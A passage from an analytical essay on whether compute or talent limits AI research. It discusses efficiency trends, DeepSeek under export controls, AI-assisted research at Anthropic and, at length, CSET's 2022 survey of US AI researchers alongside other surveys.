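Frontier developers have so far behaved like the laboratory with 30 experiments. Their algorithms became several times more efficient each year, while the compute in their training runs also grew about fivefold a year. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that the two trends are linked, because each increase in scale brings a smaller improvement and would soon cost too much without efficiency gains. The same thing has happened with inference. The paper reports that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. Lower prices helped create the demand that filled data centres in 2026.

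For researchers outside these companies, the benefit of better algorithms depends on their aim. A linguist who needs a model of a fixed quality to analyse old texts needs less computing power every year. An academic who wants to study the companies' latest models, or similar ones, gains much less, because the companies use the same improvements on far more chips. A developer with a thousand times as much computing power as a university keeps that advantage if everyone's algorithms become six times as efficient.

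### Tests on small budgets

Two sets of experiments directly measured the amount of computing power that skill can save. In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University studied engineering skill, and a benchmark from October 2026 tested the choice of experiments.

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked in *$100K or 100 Days* how long academics would need to pretrain well-known models on the GPUs they have. The paper's survey found that a typical academic could use about four GPUs for days at a time. The models ranged from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters and included Pythia language models, the older language model RoBERTa and several image-recognition models.

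The researchers estimated training times by timing a few steps on each combination of model and GPUs and multiplying by the number of steps in the original training run. Then they looked for faster settings without changing the model or the way it learned. Some settings make the code run faster. Others save memory but slow the computation somewhat, for example by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, or by dividing the model's parameters among the GPUs. The team tried up to 22 combinations of the memory-saving methods for each case, nearly 3,000 configurations in all, and used about 2,000 GPU-hours. The table shows the best training times in days.

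| Model | 4 RTX 3090s (gaming GPUs) | 4 A100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 4 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 15 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 32 |
| RoBERTa, 350 million | 266 | 100 | 23 |
| ViT (images), 325 million | 45 | 14 | 4 |

The billion-parameter Pythia model originally took 64 GPUs three days to train, or 192 GPU-days. With the best settings, four A100s could train it in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, compared with 41 days with ordinary settings. Across the Pythia models, the best settings were 4.3 times as fast as ordinary ones on average. Khandelwal and colleagues needed about a third as many GPU-days as the original training runs of all the models, partly because their chips were newer.

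General knowledge of the methods was not enough to find the best settings. The median combination of memory-saving methods took 2.3 times as long as the best one and was slower than using none. The best combinations often saved time because they freed memory for larger batches, which kept the GPUs busier.

Spending more could also shorten training. Four H100s cost $130,000 with the rest of the machine and would train the billion-parameter model in 8 days, while two gaming GPUs cost $4,000 and would take 108 days. The paper's title comes from this choice. Careful buying could also save money, since two H100s for $60,000 were about as fast as four A100s for $85,000.

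These savings matter a great deal to a group whose project is slightly too large for its machines, but they are too small to let such a group work at frontier scale. Four A100s at 40 percent utilisation would take about 1,300 years to complete GPT-4's training run, and a threefold saving would still leave more than 400 years.

Choosing better experiments can save compute too. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended problems like those frontier developers work on. The person or model being tested designs an experiment, reads the results and decides what to try next. The same AI coding agent does the programming for everyone, so programming ability doesn't affect the comparison. Each attempt ends after 40 H100-hours of compute or 120 hours of elapsed time. The study recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as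 the standard to beat.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard, needing about 17 GPU-hours to get as far as the best expert got in 40. The size of the advantage is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Each run cost about a thirtieth as much as an average human one. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but their final scores had not accelerated in the same way.

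Sherburn's result is good evidence that judgement can replace some compute in small experiments. The whole budget for one attempt was $80, at $2 per GPU-hour. Nobody has published a similar test with experiments that cost millions of dollars, where a laboratory can afford only a few attempts and good judgement might save even more. But large experiments may also produce surprises that even the best judgement can't predict from small ones.

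### Chinese developers under export controls

Chinese developers have plenty of skilled labour, but US export controls limit their supply of chips, which is the situation the substitution formula describes. The United States restricted sales of its best AI chips to China in October 2022. NVIDIA responded with the H800, which did 16-bit arithmetic about as fast as the H100 but had slower links to other chips. In October 2023, the government restricted the H800 as well.

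DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.79 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 per hour. A few months earlier, Meta had used about 31 million H100-hours, or about 11 times as many, to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, and V3 did better on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. Five months of progress at sixfold a year would explain only about a twofold saving, so DeepSeek's saving relative to Meta was much larger than the trend. Its engineers used a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. They also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle data traffic, which helped make up for the H800's slower links.

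The $5.6 million figure for V3 leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek's report acknowledges. If final training runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the total would be between $25 million and $58 million. DeepSeek also had more chips than it used for V3. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the company had access to around 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, including weaker versions made for China. This weakens the argument, often made by people who doubt that compute is the bottleneck, that V3 proves a shortage leads to better algorithms.

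Supporters of export controls can quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told the Chinese news site 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Liang also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result, because weaker training methods doubled the compute they needed and less efficient use of data doubled it again. If that was right, a shortage of chips had not yet made Chinese algorithms better than American ones.

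Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost consistent with the normal fall in prices. Amodei supports export controls and competes with DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's later statements also suggest that efficiency did not remove its need for computing power. Its December 2025 report on V3.2 says the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and that DeepSeek planned to use more.

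Other Chinese developers have described a shortage of compute specifically for research. Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of the team's compute, while OpenAI could put huge amounts into next-generation research. Lin put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent or less.

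Both sides can cite this case because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have achieved with ten times as many chips. The shortage may have made its engineers work harder on efficiency, but with more chips they could have used the same methods in larger experiments. DeepSeek may also have needed fewer experiments because it was following others. Its success rules out the extreme case in which σ is close to zero and skill is useless without a matching number of chips. It doesn't show that chips were unimportant, and the people who ran short of them say they were important.

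### When AI systems do the research

AI systems are now making research labour much more plentiful. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. This is close to the thought experiment in which labour grows tenfold and chips do not.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A small team there spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80 percent of the current speedup. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.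 The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much extra labour it would take to double the pace of capabilities progress. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute, so if training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and σ is 1, labour has to grow by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises the figure to about tenfold because each new improvement is harder to find than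 the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

The result depends heavily on σ, which measures how easily labour can substitute for compute. If σ were 0.5, with equal weights on labour and compute, no amount of labour could more than double research output without more experimental compute, so algorithms could hardly improve two to three times as fast. Either σ is higher than 0.5, or Anthropic's researchers also got a lot more compute for experiments.

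Tadepalli argues that Anthropic's researchers also got more compute for experiments. METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the speedup, but that does not include the compute researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers produce many more ideas has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test those ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. To double progress, labour alone would have to grow 3.5-fold, while labour and compute together would each only have to double. In this model, AI assistance explains less than half of the speedup. Tadepalli infers the increase in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives, and the company has not published figures that would confirm or refute it. However, its total spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year.

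Whether plentiful labour makes chips more valuable also depends on σ. The table shows how much research output rises when a laboratory doubles its compute, calculated from the formula with equal weights.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the original amount of labour | 33% | 41% | 46% |
| With ten times as much labour | 83% | 41% | 21% |

Cheap labour makes compute a much tighter bottleneck if compute and labour are complements, and a looser one if they are substitutes. One of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates implies that they are complements, and the other implies that they are substitutes.

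The quality of AI labour matters as well as the amount. An AI system that chooses experiments 2.3 times as efficiently, as Opus 5.5 did in Sherburn's test, effectively multiplies a laboratory's computing power by 2.3. At σ = 0.5, a laboratory with ten times its original labour would then produce 3.7 times its original output, rather than 1.8 times. Better judgement can therefore partly offset the extra demand for chips created by adding more AI researchers.

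But AI systems that do research also need chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the AI workforce is the number of copies that a company's inference compute can run, so a developer has to divide its GPUs between running these systems and running experiments. Compute would then limit both. A university group can avoid part of this problem by renting AI assistance from a developer. If its GPUs used to stand idle because nobody had time to write the code, that assistance may soon keep them busy and leave experiments waiting.

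## The 2022 Georgetown survey of AI researchers

Estimates of how easily labour can replace chips come mostly from a handful of companies. To find out what limits other researchers, CSET surveyed people who work on AI across the United States in the summer of 2022. It published the results in an April 2023 report, *The Main Resource is the Human*, and then in *Resource Democratization*, a paper that Gelles and colleagues presented at AAAI-24. Both conclude that a shortage of talent or data holds back most researchers more than a shortage of compute. The survey is the most direct evidence against the claim that compute limits the ordinary AI researcher.

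### Whom CSET asked

CSET started with people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. It kept the 27,172 who had a US affiliation at the time and whose email addresses it could find. Company researchers publish less in such places, so CSET added a second list from LinkedIn of machine-learning engineers, people with similar job titles, and technical staff at 46 AI startups. It picked about 5,000 of these profiles at random and found email addresses for 3,894.

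The team tested the questions in interviews with AI researchers, then sent pilot versions to three random samples of 500 people. Most of the others received the survey in June 2022. An opening question screened out anyone who didn't "build, develop, study, or maintain" AI systems at least some of the time. Everyone else got 30 to 35 closed questions and one open question, and the median respondent finished in eight minutes.

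CSET received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, and used both. Of those who finished, 67 percent worked at universities, 29 percent in industry and 3 percent in government. Most industry respondents worked at companies with more than 500 employees. People could name more than one field. The most common were computer vision (151 people) and natural language processing (143), while 80 people named reinforcement learning and 72 named robotics.

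### A response rate below 2 percent

Of the 31,066 people on the two lists, 1.7 percent responded and 1.3 percent finished the survey. These rates are low even for surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives response rates of 15 percent for the group's 2023 survey and 4 percent for another team's.

In CSET's May 2023 webinar *How important is compute to the future of AI?*, Musser, the report's lead author, answered criticism of the response rate by noting that many of the email addresses came from old papers and that CSET knew some of their owners no longer read them. That is a fair point, but even if half the addresses were dead, only 3.4 percent of the people who got the email would have responded.

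Musser also argued that the number of responses matters more than the response rate, and said this was the second-largest survey of AI researchers Musser knew of. More responses do reduce the effect of chance, and with 410, a figure near 50 percent has a margin of error of about five percentage points. But they don't correct for any differences between the people who answer and those who don't.

Uneven response rates could have skewed the results of the question about a doubled budget, on which about a fifth of respondents chose compute as their first purchase. Suppose a third of the researchers on the lists would have chosen compute, but only 1 percent of them responded, compared with 2 percent of everyone else. Compute would then be the first choice of a fifth of respondents, as CSET found. If researchers who wanted compute were instead twice as likely to respond as everyone else, only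 about 11 percent of all researchers on the lists would have put it first.

The ranking of the answers is more reliable than the percentages. About 2.6 times as many respondents would hire people first as would buy compute first. If the two were equally popular among all researchers, those who preferred hiring must have been 2.6 times as likely to respond. That is possible, but it would be a large difference in response rates between groups that received the same email.

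CSET had few ways to check for such differences, partly because, to protect privacy, it asked respondents for little personal information. Musser said in the CSET webinar that academic respondents were split fairly evenly among universities ranked in the world's top 50, from 51 to 200, and lower. But according to Gelles and colleagues, that count included the email domains of people who were invited but did not reply. It is therefore better evidence of the range of universities CSET contacted than of the range that responded.

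### What made projects succeed

CSET asked respondents to think of the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field, and to rate how important several factors had been to its success. Ninety percent rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important, compared with 52 percent for "large amounts of compute" and 51 percent for "unique data".

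The wording favours talent. Almost any successful research project needs specialised knowledge, but many need only moderate compute. Someone whose project depended completely on four GPUs could truthfully say that large amounts of compute were unimportant. Researchers rating the importance of talent are also partly rating themselves. A project can also depend on skills the team already has, so the 90 percent figure is weak evidence of a talent shortage.

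CSET also asked about each person's most compute-intensive project in the same five years. For 67 percent of respondents, this was also the project that had contributed most. The overlap is hard to interpret. It may mean that their best work tended to need more compute than the rest, but someone who had completed only two projects would have an even chance of naming the same one twice.

### What researchers would buy first

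The budget question comes closer to testing what holds research back, because respondents had to choose one priority. They imagined that the budget of their current or latest project had doubled, and named the first thing they would spend the extra money on. Fifty-two percent would hire people, about a fifth would buy more or better compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

The 52 percent combines two answers, "hiring researchers" and "hiring more programmers or engineers". Combining them makes sense for comparing people with chips, but an engineer may also help a group get more out of the chips it already has. In the Brown University tests, careful settings made Pythia language models train about four times as fast. Some respondents who wanted an engineer may therefore have been short of compute too.

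Many academics also get compute that doesn't come out of their project's budget. Eighty-two percent of academic respondents used machines on their own premises, and 46 percent used only those. Researchers whose university has already paid for their GPUs would naturally spend a larger grant on people. Their answers then show what they need in addition to that compute, and might be quite different without it.

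A doubled budget may also be too small for a compute-heavy project, so someone who wants to train a large model might sensibly spend the extra money on a student's time.

### How often shortages changed research plans

CSET then asked respondents how often in the past two years they had rejected, revised or abandoned a project because they lacked compute, data or available researchers. They answered on a five-point scale, and CSET compared the answers for each pair of resources.

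| Comparison | Rejected projects | Revised projects | Abandoned projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and compute | Data more often | Data more often | Data more often |
| Researchers and compute | Researchers more often | No clear difference | Researchers more often |
| Data and researchers | No clear difference | Data more often | No clear difference |

CSET used a statistical test designed for separate groups of people, although the same people had answered about all three resources. This probably made differences harder to detect, so the clear ones are likely to be real, but the test could have missed a small difference between compute and researchers as reasons for revising projects.

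Forty-three percent of respondents had never rejected a project because they lacked compute, but 76 percent had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. Researchers who lack compute can often make an experiment smaller instead of abandoning it. They can train a smaller model, try fewer settings or repeat a test three times instead of ten. Scaling down a project is harder when the necessary data don't exist or nobody has time to do the work.

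A shortage of compute may therefore mostly harm projects that go ahead. The revised version could be nearly as good as the original or too small to convince anyone. One respondent complained that papers are often "rejected on the grounds of limited experiments" when a lack of compute limited the experiments. CSET asked how often people revised their projects, which doesn't show how much worse the projects became.

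### Past and future progress

The survey also asked respondents how strongly they agreed that each of five factors had driven progress in AI as a whole over the past decade, and that it would do so over the next. The table shows the share who strongly agreed.

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra compute | 59% | 40% | −19 |
| Additional or improved data | 47% | 44% | −3 |
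| Stronger support for AI work | 33% | 42% | +9 |
| A larger number of researchers | 32% | 35% | +3 |
| Improved algorithms | 31% | 53% | +22 |

Only the changes for algorithms and compute were statistically significant. Compute fell from first place to fourth. CSET took this as a warning against assuming that the next decade would be like the last.

These answers don't fully fit the report's emphasis on talent. For both decades, fewer respondents strongly agreed about "more researchers in the field" than about compute. Musser said in the webinar that compute had the lowest figure for the next decade, but the published table gives 40 percent for compute and 35 percent for more researchers. Musser also pointed out that better algorithms need talented people. Respondents may have thought progress depends more on good ideas from a few people than on the number of researchers.

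CSET's own report gave another reason for caution, quoted in *The AI innovation race*, a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The report said researchers tend to find progress less interesting when it comes from more compute than from their own creativity. It added that the success of compute over ingenuity was "a bitter lesson that has perhaps still not been entirely internalized" by researchers. If so, they may have predicted the kind of progress they would like to see.

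Four years later, the respondents' prediction about algorithms looks right, since Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent progress. But that doesn't show they were right that compute would matter less.

### Universities and companies

CSET asked respondents how much money and how many GPU-hours they had spent on compute for their most compute-intensive project of the past five years. Academics had spent significantly less money than industry researchers, but CSET found no significant difference in GPU-hours. It had expected a wide gap in compute between universities and companies.

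CSET's data are compatible with academics and industry researchers using equal amounts of computing power, but also with a moderate gap that a survey of this size could miss. If the two groups did use equal amounts, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one CSET found about one time in five. Eighteen percent of industry respondents gave neither a cost nor a number of GPU-hours, compared with 9 percent of academics. If some of those industry respondents worked on large projects that their employers kept secret, the comparison underestimates what industry uses.

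GPU-hours also don't account for differences between chips. In the Brown University tests, A100s trained a billion-parameter model more than four times as fast as the same number of gaming GPUs. Both kinds of chip were on sale before the survey.

There is evidence that academics had weaker hardware, so equal GPU-hours in CSET's survey probably didn't mean equal compute. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) looked at papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in AI. Teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams' hardware. That figure describes whole set-ups, so some of the gap may come from having more chips, which GPU-hours already count. It would therefore be wrong to multiply CSET's GPU-hours by five.

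Comparing sectors can't show much about the few companies that train the largest models, because the typical industry respondent's compute use was closer to an academic's than to that of a team training GPT-3. At the working speed that CSET's 2022 brief assumed for an A100, training GPT-3 would take about 530,000 GPU-hours, which falls in the survey's top category, above 500,000. So few respondents were in the highest categories that Gelles and colleagues combined everyone above 50,000 GPU-hours when they charted concern about compute.

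Musser made a similar distinction in the webinar. A "compute divide" can mean that industry in general has more compute than academia, or that a few large companies have far more than anyone else. CSET's results are evidence against a very large general divide, but they provide little evidence about the gap between the largest companies and everyone else.

Academics did report one clear disadvantage. They were significantly more likely than industry researchers to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it over two years. But they were only slightly more concerned that a lack of compute would prevent them from contributing to AI in the next decade, and the difference wasn't significant.

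Compute also didn't seem to be the main thing drawing academics to industry. According to Gilbert + Tobin, 70 percent named better pay as an important reason to move, and 35 percent named better computing resources. That is still a substantial minority, and academics who had already left for better hardware would have answered as industry researchers.

### The heaviest users

Differences between heavy and light users of compute were much clearer than those between universities and companies. The more GPU-hours people had used on their largest project, the more they worried about having enough compute in future. Academics whose largest project had used more than 50,000 GPU-hours were the most worried group. Using 50,000 GPU-hours is equivalent to running about 68 GPUs for a month, and would cost $100,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

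Heavy users were also more likely to change their plans because they lacked compute. They more often chose compute as their first purchase and considered it more important to past and future AI progress. These answers suggest that a fairly small group of researchers is short of compute.

Musser offered two possible reasons why researchers use such different amounts of compute. Everyone might want to do compute-intensive work, but only some people can get the GPUs. Or researchers might self-select, choosing different subjects and methods, only some of which benefit from more compute. If access were the whole explanation, the people with the least compute should be the most worried. CSET found the opposite, so Musser thought self-selection explained at least part of the pattern.

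Access to computing power may affect which subjects researchers choose. A student in a department with four GPUs may choose a subject that needs only four, become good at it and stop wanting more. Ten years later, you couldn't tell from a one-time survey whether this person had freely chosen a subject with modest needs. Following researchers over several years would help, as would giving GPUs to a random selection of light users and seeing whether their research changed.

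The pattern may also explain why policymakers hear so much about compute. Musser suggested that academics with a lot of compute tend to work at elite universities and have better connections in Washington, but called this speculative, and the survey didn't test it. If so, the people who advise governments describe their own shortage accurately but overestimate how many colleagues share it.

### Does "talent, not compute" hold up?

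One respondent explained how someone can want more compute without feeling limited by it. This person said they would love to have compute resources, but wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things." They added that there were "several lifetimes worth of projects" in the remaining areas.

Gelles and Kinoshita gave much the same explanation in a 2024 AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* They had expected researchers to put compute ahead of everything else and were surprised when many didn't. They came to think that academics with little compute had already found subjects and projects they could manage without much of it. They also said that more compute might still benefit new researchers and might help solve problems that are out of reach today.

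Someone who gave up work on large models in 2019 for lack of compute could truthfully have told CSET in 2022 that they hadn't rejected any project for that reason in the past two years. They might also have chosen an engineer over GPUs, because an engineer would help more with their current work. The survey answers show what would help researchers with the projects they have, but some might have chosen very different projects if they had always had plenty of compute.

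How much research is lost this way depends on what researchers work on instead. If there are several lifetimes' worth of good projects that need few GPUs, a researcher may lose little by switching to one of them. The field could lose more, because universities would leave certain questions to companies even if every academic stayed busy.

CSET's main invitation list included only researchers who had published in a leading venue by 2021. It left out people who had quit research because they couldn't get enough compute, unless they were on the industry list. It also left out people whose experiments were too small for a leading venue to accept. There may not be many such people, but a shortage would have hurt them most. The list also excluded researchers outside the United States, many of whom have less compute than American researchers.

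"Talent" also means different things in different questions. It means the skill of people already on the team in the question about successful projects, new employees in the budget question, and having researchers available in the question about changed plans. A group may lack researchers because suitable people are rare or because it can't pay another salary. Only the first is a shortage of talent in the usual sense, and a larger grant would solve the second.

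The strongest objection to the headline finding may be that it counts every researcher equally. Tim Hwang, who moderated the webinar, argued to Musser that language models were the most important recent breakthrough in AI and needed a lot of compute. If most progress comes from a few large projects, the typical researcher's needs are a poor guide to what limits progress. Musser replied that governments don't usually try to guess which basic research will be most valuable. They fund many kinds and let industry develop what proves useful. That is a good reason to pay attention to the typical researcher, but it doesn't show that compute matters less for progress overall.

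The survey also predates the release of ChatGPT by about five months, and many researchers have since started working with large models. In a 2023 opinion article in The Hill, *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, Musser pointed out that about three-quarters of the latest notable models with known compute were language models, although far fewer than three-quarters of AI researchers worked on them. Later figures partly support his point. *Chasing Compute* identified 5,889 papers on foundation models among the 34,828 that major computer science conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, or about one in six. Most of the papers were on other topics, but work on foundation models was too common to treat as an exception.

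Gelles and colleagues caution that they surveyed too few heavy compute users, language-model researchers, startup employees and academics who relied entirely on cloud computing to draw strong conclusions about any of these groups. Gilbert + Tobin relays a finding that startups still prioritized talent and credited their success more to data than to compute, but only 35 of the respondents who gave a company size worked at companies with 500 or fewer employees.

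Later writers sometimes drop these qualifications. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites the survey for the finding that most academic researchers don't feel primarily constrained by compute. It then cites other studies that found that unequal access to compute limits researchers' contributions to frontier work. The two findings are compatible, since most academics don't do frontier work.

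The survey supports a more limited claim than the headline, which is that in mid-2022, extra people or data would have helped most of the US researchers who responded with their existing projects more than extra compute would have. The headline is doubtful for heavy users of compute, and the survey offers almost no evidence either way about frontier developers.

### The authors' earlier position and the public materials

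Two of the report's five authors, Musser and Lohn, had written CSET's 2022 brief, in which they argued that growth in compute couldn't continue at its old pace and that policymakers should pay more attention to talent. Musser told the webinar that this work on compute trends had led to the survey, because the trends described a few notable models and the team wanted to know about the rest of the field. Lohn isn't an author of the conference paper, but he commented on it, according to its acknowledgements.

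The authors had therefore published an opinion on the subject before they ran the survey. This is common in research and doesn't make the answers wrong, but it could have affected how they worded the questions or which headline they chose. They did publish results that weaken their case, such as the 76 percent who had revised projects and the worries of heavy users.

CSET has put the full questionnaire online, along with the code it used to choose whom to contact and to analyse the answers, so readers can check some of its work. It has also published versions of the main charts that leave out partial responses. Another set of charts adds 47 responses that CSET received through professional networks and excluded from its main analysis. Adding them doesn't change the core results.

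CSET has not released the individual answers because the study's ethics rules don't allow it. The public data file contains only shuffled answers that show how the real file is organised. Outsiders can judge whether the questions were fair, but they can't test other explanations, for example by checking whether the people who wanted to hire an engineer had also revised projects for lack of compute.

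## Other surveys and why their answers differ

Most of CSET's respondents would have spent extra money on people before compute. In other surveys, respondents reported having few GPUs or giving up experiments for lack of them. These results may not contradict CSET's, because the surveys covered different researchers and hardly any required a choice between compute and something else.

### Language-technology researchers in 2021

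Natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, came to depend on large models earlier than most of AI. In July 2021, a working group of the field's main professional body, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), surveyed researchers about the downsides of this change. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reported the results two years later, so the survey looks newer than CSET's even though it was conducted 11 months earlier.

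The group emailed ACL's members and shared the survey on Twitter, and 312 people answered within 17 days. Students made up 38.5 percent of respondents, academic postdocs and heads of research groups 34.3 percent, and industry researchers 24.7 percent. Fewer than half worked in the Americas, and nobody answered from Africa.

One optional question asked roughly how many GPUs were "available to you" or, for heads of groups, to each of their researchers. Of the 229 people who gave a number, 62 percent had fewer than eight. Lee and colleagues used eight as a reference point because another team had trained BERT on eight GPUs in 24 hours. Fifteen people reported more than 100 GPUs each and accounted for 85.6 percent of the roughly 11,200 GPUs reported. They averaged about 640 each, compared with seven or eight for everyone else.

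The true inequality may be smaller. Someone who shares a cluster of 1,000 GPUs could have reported all 1,000, even if they rarely get more than ten at once. Two colleagues could also have counted the same machines.

Lee and colleagues also asked whether respondents had been "unable to run experiments important for one of your projects" in the past year because they lacked compute. Of the 312 respondents, 57.4 percent had and 36.2 percent hadn't. A year later, CSET got a similar result: 57 percent had rejected at least one project in two years for the same reason. The match is partly luck, since dropping an experiment is a smaller loss than dropping a project. Even so, the two groups seem to have experienced fairly similar shortages.

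Lee and colleagues also asked how often, with more resources, people's work "would have been valued more by the community", for example by being accepted instead of rejected. Of the respondents, 34.3 percent answered often or always, 34.3 percent sometimes, and 31.4 percent rarely or never. The paper summarises the question as whether more resources would make people's work "more valuable", which is easy to misread, because extra compute might have made these papers better or only more convincing to reviewers.

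Reviewers were a common source of demand for compute. Thirty percent of respondents had been asked in the past three years for experiments they couldn't afford, and 77 had received such requests more than once. About two-thirds of those who judged the criticism thought it was unjustified, meaning that their smaller experiments already supported their main claims. Respondents were not neutral judges of their own rejections. But where they were right, a rule requiring reviewers to justify such requests would have helped for less money than buying GPUs, and 84 percent of respondents wanted one.

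Thirty-four percent of respondents also said they often or always failed to reproduce other people's results because they lacked compute, and another 41 percent sometimes did. Students had this problem significantly more often than researchers at large companies. Three-quarters of all respondents said their work would benefit if developers released small versions of their models alongside the large ones.

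### Academics and their GPUs in 2024

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academics in April 2024 to decide which machines to use in their training tests. They spread the survey for three weeks by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions in several countries answered, and about 60 percent of them were PhD students.

Respondents to the survey reported how long they could use different numbers of GPUs for one project. A typical respondent could use four for days at a time. Better-equipped researchers could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10 percent of respondents had access to H100s, the newest GPUs at the time.

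Eighty-five percent had no monthly budget for cloud computing. Khandelwal and colleagues explain that universities usually save money by owning machines. A server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, compared with about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. If both ran constantly, the university's own server would cost about $0.57 per GPU-hour, before electricity and staff, and Amazon's would cost $1.86. The main drawback of having no cloud budget is that a group can't rent extra GPUs for a few weeks when it needs more than its university has.

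Respondents also rated their access to GPUs from one to five, and 66 percent chose three or lower. A three meant "I can run many but not all experiments that I wish to", so the 66 percent includes both people who could hardly work and people who had only occasional trouble. Even if the 50 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points.

Some complaints were about how universities shared or connected their GPUs. One researcher sometimes waited two to three days for GPUs, and another said waits got much longer before conference deadlines. Forty-one percent said their cluster didn't support jobs on more than one server.

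Access also varied greatly between institutions. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming GPUs in a desktop computer and no cluster, and a researcher in Oman had trouble finding GPUs at all. A Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s soon.

Few newer figures seem to exist. In November 2026, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, a paper about access to research careers, still relied on these 50 people's answers for the number of GPUs a typical academic can use and the share of academics with no cloud budget.

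### What would have slowed AI down?

In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the research group AI Impacts asked about progress in the whole field instead of each person's own work. It contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses (17 percent) between June and August 2022, around the same time as CSET's survey. Random subsets of respondents estimated how much less AI would have progressed if one input had been scarcer over the past decade or a similar period.

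| Input | Imagined change | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Cost falls 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Training datasets | Half the effort spent on improving them | 50% |
| Algorithms | Half the progress | 50% |
| Funding | Half as much | 35% |
| Researcher effort | Half as much, at the same quality | 25% |

Compute came first and researchers last, which looks like the opposite of CSET's result. But the hardware question involved a larger change than the other questions, which only halved the input. Hardware would have cost four times as much by the end of the period, so the same money would have bought a quarter as much.

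A rough correction is to assume that each halving of hardware leaves the same fraction of progress. If two halvings leave 40 percent, one would leave about 63 percent (0.63 × 0.63 is 0.40), a loss of 37 percent instead of 60. That is still more than the loss from halving researcher effort, but less than the losses for data and algorithms. The correction may go too far, because the fourfold price difference would have opened up gradually, while the other inputs would have been halved throughout.

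The group repeated the questions in October 2023 with researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people replied, 15 percent of those contacted. Cheaper computing again came first, while researcher effort and algorithms came last. Grace and colleagues didn't think this made compute the dominant cause of progress, because the estimates for the five inputs were fairly close together. Surprisingly many answers were also 0 or 100 percent, which suggested that some people had misunderstood the questions.

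These results don't contradict CSET's survey, because CSET's respondents also credited the past decade's progress to compute more often than to growth in the number of researchers. A researcher could reasonably believe that cheap chips drove that progress and still need a programmer more than a GPU.

In an earlier survey that considered only compute, 51.2 percent of participants thought unlimited computing resources would at least double the rate of progress in AI research (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019). They might have given equally high estimates for unlimited data or talent, so the result can't show which input matters most.

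### The AAAI question about scaling

The most quoted recent survey comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) invited its whole community to answer questions for a report on the future of AI research. It received 475 responses, 67 percent from people working mainly at universities and 19 percent from people in corporate research. Just over half the respondents were in North America.

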